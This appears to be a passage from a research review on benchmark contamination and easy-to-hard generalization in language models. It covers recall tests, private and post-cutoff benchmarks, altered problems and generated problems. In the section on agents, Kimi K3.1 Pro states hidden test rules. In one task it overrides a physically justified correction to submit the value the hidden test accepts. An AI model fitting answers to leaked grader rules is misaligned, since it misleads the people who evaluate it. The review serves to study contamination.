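Removing credit only for items detected as exposed corrects too little, because exposed items that the test misses keep full credit. HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval but checks the programs more thoroughly, and some of its reference programs differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% of the matching reference programs. If an item counts as exposed only when the model reproduces both, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.7% on HumanEval but only from 84.8% to 78.7% on HumanEval+.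 If reproducing the question is enough, the HumanEval+ score falls to 1.2%. The correction also misses reworded items and any general advantage from practice on the leaked ones.

Comparing accuracy on the written-out items with accuracy on the others is more informative. On GPQA-Main, the published percentages imply that ERNIE correctly answered 118 of the 155 written-out questions (76%) and 147 of the other 293 (50%). The other three models scored between 48% and 51% on the whole test. One would expect this pattern if ERNIE had about the same ability as the others and gained from the leak. The written-out questions may instead be easier, which could be checked by looking at the other models' accuracy on the same 155 questions. The 26-point gap is much wider than the 6-point gap on GSM8K, which fits the larger effect of exposure on hard items.

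ERNIE also got 37 of the 155 GPQA questions wrong in the ordinary evaluation, although it had written out each of them with the correct answer under a different prompt. A model can therefore recall an answer under one prompt and fail to use it under another, which may also happen between the conditions of an easy-to-hard experiment.

### Agents that state hidden test rules

Recall can also appear in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In Terminal-Bench, an agent follows instructions in a computer environment, and hidden tests then check the result. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 still followed the original rule.

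*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule on nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on one. When the researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 tasks for K3.1 Pro and six of 66 for K3. In a task about the radioactivity of food, K3.1 Pro thought a correction was physically justified but rejected it, citing an instruction that was not in the task. It then submitted a value that the hidden test accepted.

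An automatic judge produced these counts, and some of the rules may have been guessable. For example, in a task that asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but many textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices. The edited task is stronger evidence, because a model could not have inferred a rule from instructions that contradict it.

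### What a positive or negative result supports

If a model reproduces a long, unpredictable test item but hardly ever reproduces comparable items published after its training, the best explanation is that the item or a copy of it was in the training data. This is enough to reject the claim that the hard test was new to the model. It does not show that the model answered from memory, as Qwen's results on AIME 2024 demonstrate. To estimate the effect of exposure on easy-to-hard transfer, an experimenter would have to calculate SGR separately for recited items and for other items of similar difficulty, although the model would probably have seen some of the items it did not recite.

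A positive result from the order test or CoDeC applies to the whole benchmark. It gives a reason to distrust the model's score, but it does not identify which items to remove. A positive CoDeC result may also come from legitimate training on similar problems.

A negative result rules out only the exposure that the test would have detected. Testers can estimate how much it detects by running the same procedure on text that they know the model trained on, with about the same length and number of copies as the suspected leak. If the procedure finds only a tenth of the known cases, finding nothing in the benchmark is very weak evidence that the model was not exposed to it. A low completion rate is especially weak evidence when the model is post-trained, since the Qwen3 base models completed far more of MATH-500 than their post-trained versions did. Even on a base model, a sensitive completion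 test gives evidence only that the model did not memorize the problems word for word. The model could still have trained on reworded solutions.

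## Private, post-cutoff and unsolved test problems

Searches of training data and tests of a model's behaviour can show that the model was exposed to a problem, but they cannot rule out exposure. Experimenters can avoid this limitation by choosing problems whose solutions could not have been in the training data. They can write new problems and keep them private, use problems published after the model's developers collected their data, or use problems that nobody has solved.

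If a model correctly answers a private or post-cutoff problem, it did not copy a published solution to that problem, although it may have trained on a closely related problem. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem has produced a solution that no one had published, perhaps using known methods.

### A private twin of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a private test set modeled on GSM8K. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that number, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each of the resulting 2,108 problems without seeing the intended answer, and about a third of the problems failed this check. After a further audit, the researchers discarded 170 more so that the answers would be about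 as large as those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

If GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard, a drop in accuracy from the first to the second measures a model's advantage on the public benchmark. Most of the checks therefore concerned difficulty. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. The reported spread gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to 1.1 problems for that difference, so GSM1k may be slightly easier or about a tenth harder. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication scored similarly on both sets.

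| Models | Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k |
|---|---|
| Worst performers | About 8 points |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 6 points |
| Phi and Mistral families | Drops at almost every size |
| Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families | The same pattern, but weaker |
| GPT, Claude, Gemini and Mistral Large | Little or none |
| Llemma | Little |

For a model with a true accuracy of 85% on both sets, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 3 points in either direction. The largest gaps are well outside that range. Even so, Phi-2 solved more than half of the new problems.

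Memorizing test items may not be the only cause of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between a model's gap and the probability it assigned to the GSM8K test text. A model with one of the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps, which may have given it information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. Developers can also produce a gap by collecting training data that resemble the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

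The absence of a gap is hard to interpret in strong models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems of this kind whether or not it has memorized the old ones. A model that can already solve nearly every problem on a benchmark gains little from memorization, so a twin of a harder benchmark would be a better test for contamination. Llemma's small gap is consistent with the search by Azerbayev and colleagues, who found only two GSM8K problems in its mathematical training data. The small gap does not show that the data is also free of problems from MATH, the harder benchmark that Sun and colleagues used in their easy-to-hard experiments.

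### FrontierMath and who can see it

FrontierMath is a private benchmark at the hard end of the difficulty range. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, commissioned the problems from mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check. The current version dates from June 2026 and has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. Only 12 are public.

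OpenAI, however, has access to much of the private material. It funded the benchmark and owns the original 300 problems. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians had not known about these arrangements, and that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes OpenAI's access to the previous version and compares GPT-5.4 Pro's accuracy on the shared and held-out problems.

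| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 290 | 48 |
| OpenAI has the problem and solution | 237 | 28 |
| OpenAI has the problem only | 53 | 0 |
| OpenAI has neither | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy where OpenAI has the solution | 52% | 25% |
| Accuracy where it does not | 42% | 55% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, the model would likely score higher on the shared problems. It did score 10 points higher on them in Tiers 1–3, but the 95% interval is about 15 points either way, so the data fit anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. In Tier 4 the model did worse on the shared problems, solving 7 of 28, compared with 11 of 20 held-out ones. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, where five of the eight problems it solved were held out. These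 comparisons show no sign that access helped in Tier 4, but they assume that the shared and held-out problems are equally hard.

Scores have since risen sharply. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 when Epoch tested it on the current version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 98% for that model, which means it missed one problem on a set this small. Anthropic lacks OpenAI's exclusive access, so a very high score does not require access to the solutions.

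Keeping test problems private also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. The June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. Outside researchers could not have checked most of those 147 problems. Part of any rise from old scores to new ones may also come from these changes to the test.

A private problem can also have a partly public solution. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem no model had solved before, and Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

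### How testing wears out a private set

To test a company's model, outsiders usually have to send the problems to the company's servers, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. They thought companies were unlikely to train on the queries, but kept a few problems in reserve in case any did. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so testers cannot assume GSM1k is still private for models trained after that.

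Repeated testing can inflate scores even if nobody stores the problems. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60%, tests them all on 100 private problems and publishes the best result. If the errors are independent, the expected best score is between 67% and 68%. In practice, versions of one model tend to succeed on the same problems, which reduces the inflation. The developer can limit it further by using one set of problems to choose a version and reporting that version's score on another set.

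### Contests held after the training cutoff

Competitions supply new problems every year, and anyone can inspect them afterwards. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, test models on mathematics contests within hours or days of the event. They consider this better than a private benchmark because outsiders can reproduce the results and no company gets selective access.

Researchers can also use the dates of problems to look for contamination. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records the release date of each contest problem, so a tester can compare a model's accuracy on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A sudden fall at the cutoff suggests that the model had an advantage on the older problems, while a gradual decline over the whole period could mean that the contests were getting harder.

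Balunovic and colleagues compared models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two contests, AIME and HMMT (a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT). They had to allow for the possibility that one year's problems were harder. If *d* is the effect of the difference in difficulty and *c* the effect of contamination on the older score, then

old score − new score = *c* + *d*

A single model's scores are not enough to separate *c* from *d*. The tester also needs a reference group for which *c* is zero, such as human contestants or models whose training ended before both contests. Suppose a model falls from 70% to 50%, and three earlier models of similar ability fall by 7, 8 and 9 points. Then *d* is about 8 points, which leaves about 12 points for contamination. The reference models need similar ability because harder problems lower the score less for a model that solves almost everything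 or almost nothing.

Balunovic and colleagues used human contestants' scores to predict how models would do on the 2024 contest from their 2025 scores. They matched scores by rank, so a model that scored as well as a top-10% contestant on the 2025 contest, for example, should also do so on the 2024 contest. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancies were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are probably less common in training data.

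This method assumes that the contestants were about equally able in both years, and that a change that makes problems harder for people makes them harder for models by the same amount. If the 2025 AIME happened to contain more of the problems that are hard for models, many models would show a gap, and testing more of them would not reveal the error. But the HMMT results make a general change in contest problems less likely. Wu and colleagues also found independently that a Qwen model, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete the text of some problems from the 2024 AIME but none from the 2025 AIME.

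By late 2025, the strongest models were scoring close to the maximum on these contests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME and 88.3% on HMMT, while the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. But GPT-5 came out months after both contests, so Balunovic and colleagues do not treat these scores as certain to be free of contamination. They expected contests with numerical answers to become too easy for leading models, perhaps as early as 2026. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench from its main index, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

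### How much 30 problems can show

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.5% on HMMT's 30 problems. Each model answers every problem four times, and Balunovic and colleagues treat the answers as independent trials. With *p* as the accuracy and *N* as the number of answers, the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For *p* = 0.675 and *N* = 120, this gives 67.5% ± 8.4 points, or about 59% to 76%.

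A model that cannot solve a problem will often fail all four times, so its four answers are not independent samples of its mathematical ability. If the four answers to each problem were always all right or all wrong, *N* would effectively be 30 and the interval would be about 51% to 84%. The appropriate interval for performance on other problems of this kind lies between this one and the one that treats every answer as independent. Balunovic and colleagues also took repeated samples from several models and got stable scores, but this measures how much the score varies on the same 30 problems, not how much it would change with 30 different ones.

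Comparing two contests adds uncertainty. With accuracy near 67.5% in both years, chance could produce a gap of 12 to 24 points, depending on how closely the repeated answers agree. A gap of 10 to 20 points in one model is therefore weak evidence of contamination. QwQ's 40-point gap is much harder to explain by chance.

### New dates on old problems

A contest held after the cutoff may reuse older material. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web with an AI research tool and found problems similar to 8 of the 30 in the 2025 AIME and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most of these contest problems were among the easier ones, and the researchers judged that the overall results were unaffected. Reusing hard problems would also do more than reusing easy ones to shrink the measured drop in accuracy from easy to hard problems.

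Dating the model's training can be just as difficult. Developers often publish a single knowledge cutoff, but they may continue to train the model on newer material, and a company can update a model it hosts without changing the name. If the true cutoff is later than the published one, the model may have trained on some of the supposedly new problems, which would raise its score on the "after" side and hide part of the gap. Testing within days of a contest leaves a company very little time to add the problems to the training data. Testers must also block web access, since a model that can search may find solutions published after its training.

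### Problems without a published solution

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. In September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, all unsolved as of August 2026.

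Earlier easy-to-hard studies needed hard problems with known answers to score results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this requirement by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model must prove or disprove a conjecture stated in Lean. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing open-source library, and Epoch used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, on the assumption that the existing literature contains no complete solution.

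A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The 95% interval for Astra's success rate is roughly 0.4% to 10%.

In the same run, Astra also disproved a third conjecture, a 1931 claim about sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because they had run the model before OpenAI published its prices, and at the actual prices the solution cost $405. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved two more problems, bringing the total to five at a cost of over $220,000. These extra attempts do not belong in a comparison with the other models, which did not get the same opportunities.

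The repeated solutions are also some evidence against recall. Astra disproved one conjecture six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom, after a brief examination, think the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments. A model reproducing a single overlooked paper would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

Success is more informative than failure here. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget before writing it in Lean. OpenAI's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the paper could cite a theorem that Lean's library lacked. Some conjectures might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

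As a compromise, the First Proof project uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have never published, Adamczewski and Bloom explain. This guarantees that the problems have solutions and gives some idea of their difficulty. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems, but the grading required thirty expert referees.

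Unsolved problems can be solved after they are chosen for a test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. All the models Epoch AI had tested by then had published cutoffs of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions. For models trained later, Epoch AI suggests removing the conjectures solved before the cutoff and rescoring all models on the rest. That would leave at most 51 conjectures, probably the harder ones, so a lower percentage would not necessarily mean that a later model was weaker.

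### The open problems that already had solutions

The claim that a problem is unsolved also depends on a thorough search of the literature. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek reports in *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post, but The Decoder notes that other OpenAI researchers had already repeated the claim.

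Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. By Bloom's account, the error was made by the people who announced the results, since finding forgotten papers is useful if described correctly. But an experimenter who had used Bloom's list as a test of unsolved problems would have made the same mistake as Weil. A model without web access might have learned those papers' arguments in training and reproduced them without a citation, which would have been harder to detect.

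This risk is probably smaller for the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved earlier were obscure, but mathematicians have worked on most of those in the benchmark for decades, so specialists would probably know of a solution. They can still miss one, as the FrontierMath problem's author missed the 2011 preprint. They can also miss a solution when a problem's wording is ambiguous, because a search for one version may not find a paper that settles another. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

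### Ability on unseen problems and its causes

High scores on FrontierMath and recent contests are strong evidence that leading models can solve difficult problems they have not seen, but they do not show that supervision on easy problems produced this ability. The developers do not disclose their full training data, which may include many other hard problems with expert solutions. In mathematics, they can also supervise a model on hard problems by rewarding correct answers or valid Lean proofs, without needing a person who understands the solution.

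An easy-to-hard experiment with clean test problems would still require training separate copies of one base model on easy and hard data, as Hase and colleagues did. It would also require many more problems than one contest provides. If hard training raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on 30 problems, the supervision gap would be only six problems, and one more correct answer after easy training would raise SGR by 0.17. FrontierMath Erdős is currently too difficult for this purpose, because even Astra solved only two conjectures in the fixed-budget run.

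Even then, the experiment would not show how much the base model had learned from similar hard problems in pretraining. To find that out, researchers would need to control the pretraining data as well as the test.

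## Altered and generated problems

Researchers can get enough problems for an easy-to-hard experiment by altering published ones so that a memorized answer becomes wrong. Altered problems also show how much a model depends on the published versions. Researchers can also write a program that generates problems at a chosen level of difficulty, which lets them train a model on problems up to one level and test it at every level above.

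### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates. Each template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions on them, for example that a total must divide evenly so the answer is a whole number. The researchers generated 50 versions from each template, making 50 tests of 100 problems each. Every version of a problem needs the same reasoning steps, so a model that can work through the original should do about equally well on the others.

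Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was clearest for some small open models, such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5, and negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. Recall would produce this pattern, because a memorized answer is still correct after the names change but usually not after the numbers do. Harder arithmetic would produce it too, although Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original ranges and checked that models could still calculate with them.

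The count of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models were tested on the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have slightly more convenient numbers than the new versions, nearly every model would do better on them even if they were not in its training data.

Chance alone can explain the spread of scores across the 50 tests, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also take as a sign of fragile reasoning. The spread was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 problems would typically be about 18 points apart.

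A further experiment used problems with an added clause that had no bearing on the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and including eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt did not help some models. These results show that models were easily distracted, but a model could have that weakness whether or not it had trained on GSM8K.

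### Changes that defeat the original method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains two altered versions of each of 279 level-5 problems from MATH. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both versions have new answers and stay as close as possible to the original wording.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are chosen at random, and the solver must find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 consecutive groups, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. That puts the second presenter in the middle seat, which leaves 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten errors, it reduced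 the problem to the original one and answered 1/12.

The table shows accuracy for seven of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
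| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Of the original problems, 164 came from MATH's public training set and 115 from its test set. This split helps identify recall, because developers commonly train on the training set. The clearest case is MetaMath-13B, which solved 32% of the originals from the training set but only 7% of their simple versions. On problems from the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple versions.

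Averaged over all 18 models, the simple changes lowered scores by about 4 points on problems from the training set but only 0.1 points on problems from the test set. If the models had been recalling many answers to test problems, the simple changes should have lowered those scores too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 67 of the 115 test-set originals and 62 of their simple versions. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of this model could complete the text of more than half of MATH-500, so a bigger drop might have been expected. The result suggests that the model could solve most of these problems with new numbers, even if it had memorized the originals. It does not show how the model learned to do so. Seeing a full solution could teach a model a method that works with any numbers, and the simple versions would not detect that.

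Huang and colleagues contrast their results with those on Functional-MATH, an earlier set of MATH problems with changed numbers, where a different group of models lost 58% to 80% of their original scores. They attribute the improvement to newer models being more robust to simple changes. Stronger models also lost less on the hard versions, where o1-mini dropped 16 points and GPT-4o dropped 28. The newest models in either study, o1 and Gemini 2.0, are well behind the leading models of 2026, so these figures should not be applied to current systems.

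### When the altered problem is harder

An obvious objection to the hard versions is that a model that had never seen MATH would probably score lower on them too, because they are harder. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the added difficulty. Their annotators raised the degrees of polynomials, removed symmetries that simplified the problem, and made numbers too large for brute-force search. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a study of how models respond to changed numbers, also notes that these changes make the problems more complex.

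On average, accuracy was 21 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals for training-set problems, and 18 points lower for test-set problems. The simple changes had barely lowered accuracy on the test-set problems, so recall of their particular answers can explain very little of the 18-point drop. Added difficulty could explain all of it, but so could a habit of applying the original method where it no longer works.

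Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models to estimate how common that habit was. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions. If the samples are representative, such errors would account for about half of o1-mini's 16-point drop, but with only 20 answers, their true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%.

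The same habit could affect easy-to-hard experiments that use solved examples in the prompt, as Hase and colleagues did. When Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, nearly all the models did better on the simple version. On the hard version, the example corrected 24% to 40% of the errors of large proprietary models, but it also made models fail some problems they had previously solved. The net gain was less than 5 points for most models. An easy example can mislead a model if the harder problem looks similar but needs a different method.

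Zhang and colleagues used human solvers and models trained before the original problems were published as controls for GSM1k. The same controls would also help to separate the effects of difficulty and recall here.

### Generating problems at a chosen difficulty

A problem generator takes a set of parameters and a random seed, and returns a problem with its answer. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators. Some parameters control difficulty, such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word. Others change only the presentation, such as the names of variables. o3-mini's accuracy fell from the easy to the hard settings by 34 points on graph problems and by 72 points on problems about computer code.

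Those tests involved no training on the easy settings. The studies below add that training, mostly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model based on an automatic check of its final answer. Their usual algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the average reward for that problem. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

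### OMEGA: gains that flatten with difficulty

For *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 problem generators covering six areas of mathematics. (This is a different group from the Sun and colleagues who ran the 2024 easy-to-hard experiments on MATH.) The 2025 group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at levels 1 and 2, then tested it on new problems at those levels and above.

On logic puzzles, where the model started at about 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points at the training levels and 53 points at level 3. Transfer was much weaker in geometry, where the model started below 15% and gained 31 points at the training levels and 8 points on harder problems. This difference is a reason not to summarize easy-to-hard generalization in a single number.

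The limit was clearest for greatest common divisors, where a problem's level depends on how many digits the answer has. Training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10% but left level 5 at 3%. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training data also left level 5 at 3%, so overly easy training problems cannot be the only reason it did not improve.

### One task from level 5 to level 18

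Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, measured transfer much further beyond the training levels. One task, LinearDepth, consists of arithmetic word problems in which each step uses the previous step's result. A level-2 problem might say that Ana has five apples, Ben has three more than Ana and Cleo has two fewer than Ben, and ask how many Cleo has. This problem takes two steps to solve, and a level-18 problem takes 18.

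Small models were trained with RLVR on levels 1 to 5 and tested on levels 1 to 18. The table gives accuracy before and after training with problems in random order.

| Model | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 8 | Level 10 | Levels 11–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, before | 62% | 39% | 16% | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, after | 98% | 90% | 87% | 71% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before | 79% | 75% | 70% | 59% | 62% | 44% |
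| Llama 3.2 3B, after | 100% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before | 97% | 98% | 94% | 89% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, after | 100% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 88% | 75% |

The smaller Llama model went from 16% to 87% at level 6, one step beyond training, and from 5% to 60% at level 10, which has twice as many steps as any training problem. Its gain shrank to 24 points at levels 11 to 18, where the larger Llama model gained 43 points and reached 87%.

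Some decline is inevitable, because a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with the same probability *q*, its accuracy on a problem with *k* steps is

accuracy = *q*^*k*

The smaller Llama model's 90% at level 5 implies a *q* of about 0.979. At that rate it would score 81% at level 10 and average about 74% over levels 11 to 18, but it scored 60% and 27%, so its reliability on each step must have fallen as the problems got longer. For the larger model, the same calculation predicts 96% and 94%. It scored 94% and 87%, so its reliability on each step stayed much closer to constant.

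These gains are easy-to-hard transfer, and because the problems were newly generated, the models are very unlikely to have recalled the answers. It is less clear whether they learned a new skill. The larger Llama model already solved 44% of the longest problems without training, so the training probably made an existing skill more reliable. The experiment did not include a copy trained on levels 6 to 18, so the SGR cannot be calculated.

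The study's title refers to a separate question, whether a model learns more from the same problems when they are ordered by difficulty. Mordig and colleagues found no consistent benefit from this ordering, known as a curriculum. At levels 11 to 18, the smaller Llama model scored 28% with the easiest problems first and 27% with random order. Stojanovski and colleagues saw a benefit when they trained a model to spell words backwards and lengthened the words whenever its success rate passed 70%. But that was a single simple task, and the schedule adapted to the model's progress, whereas Mordig and colleagues fixed theirs in advance. Neither result changes the conclusion that training on short problems improved accuracy on longer ones.

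The training method mattered more than the order. On a task about adding up parts of a whole and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes lowered accuracy on the harder levels below the model's score before fine-tuning. Training on easy problems can therefore lower accuracy on hard ones, even when the test is uncontaminated.

### DELTA: problems the base model never solves

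If a base model can already solve a few hard problems, training may only make it succeed more often. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that a model could not solve at all. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes tasks based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it. The original game's solutions existed online only as images, so no model could have trained on programs in this language.

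In one group of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RLVR also failed, because no attempt earned a reward. DELTA therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, and it solved the 100 test puzzles as well as the 742 it had trained on.

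This is strong evidence that RLVR can teach a model to do something it could not reliably do before. The model may have had some of the skill already, despite zero successes in 128 attempts, but if that figure covers all 100 test puzzles, its average chance of success was probably below 0.03% per attempt. The result is not evidence of easy-to-hard generalization, because the training and test puzzles belonged to the same group and had about the same difficulty. The procedure failed on a harder group, PREPEND, where the model never produced a fully correct program.

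The researchers also tried replacing the partial credit with easier puzzles. They trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate groups, and finally on HAS itself. The model mastered HAS when the intermediate puzzles involved matching patterns, but not when they involved treating the colours as digits of a number and comparing it with a threshold. Since the two groups were about equally hard, the content of the easier problems must have made the difference.

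DELTA also tests easy-to-hard generalization directly. The model had to write a program that simulates objects bouncing inside a moving or rotating container and gives an object's position at a particular time. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 Basic-level problems covering six variants of the task. After training, it solved 70–85% of new Basic problems, 50–75% of Easy problems, 15–50% of Medium problems and less than 10% of Hard problems. Before training, it had solved almost none of the problems above Basic.

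In DELTA, the model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two variants it had practised separately, such as a rotating container that also moves. In OMEGA, by contrast, training on two mathematical skills separately usually brought little or no gain on problems that needed both. DELTA suggests that the results differ because parts of a program can simply be put together, while a combined mathematics problem often requires a new line of reasoning.

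### New instances and new methods

A generated problem can be new to a model even when the method for solving it is not. For example, any large pretraining corpus will contain many descriptions of the algorithm for finding a greatest common divisor. If a model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers that never appeared together in that corpus, it has not recalled the answer, but it may have learned the whole procedure in pretraining.

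*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain et al., 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, including arithmetic, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. It explicitly claims protection only against memorized instances, and counts learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. That is not strict enough for an easy-to-hard experiment, because thousands of worked 12-disk puzzles in pretraining would amount to supervision on hard problems.

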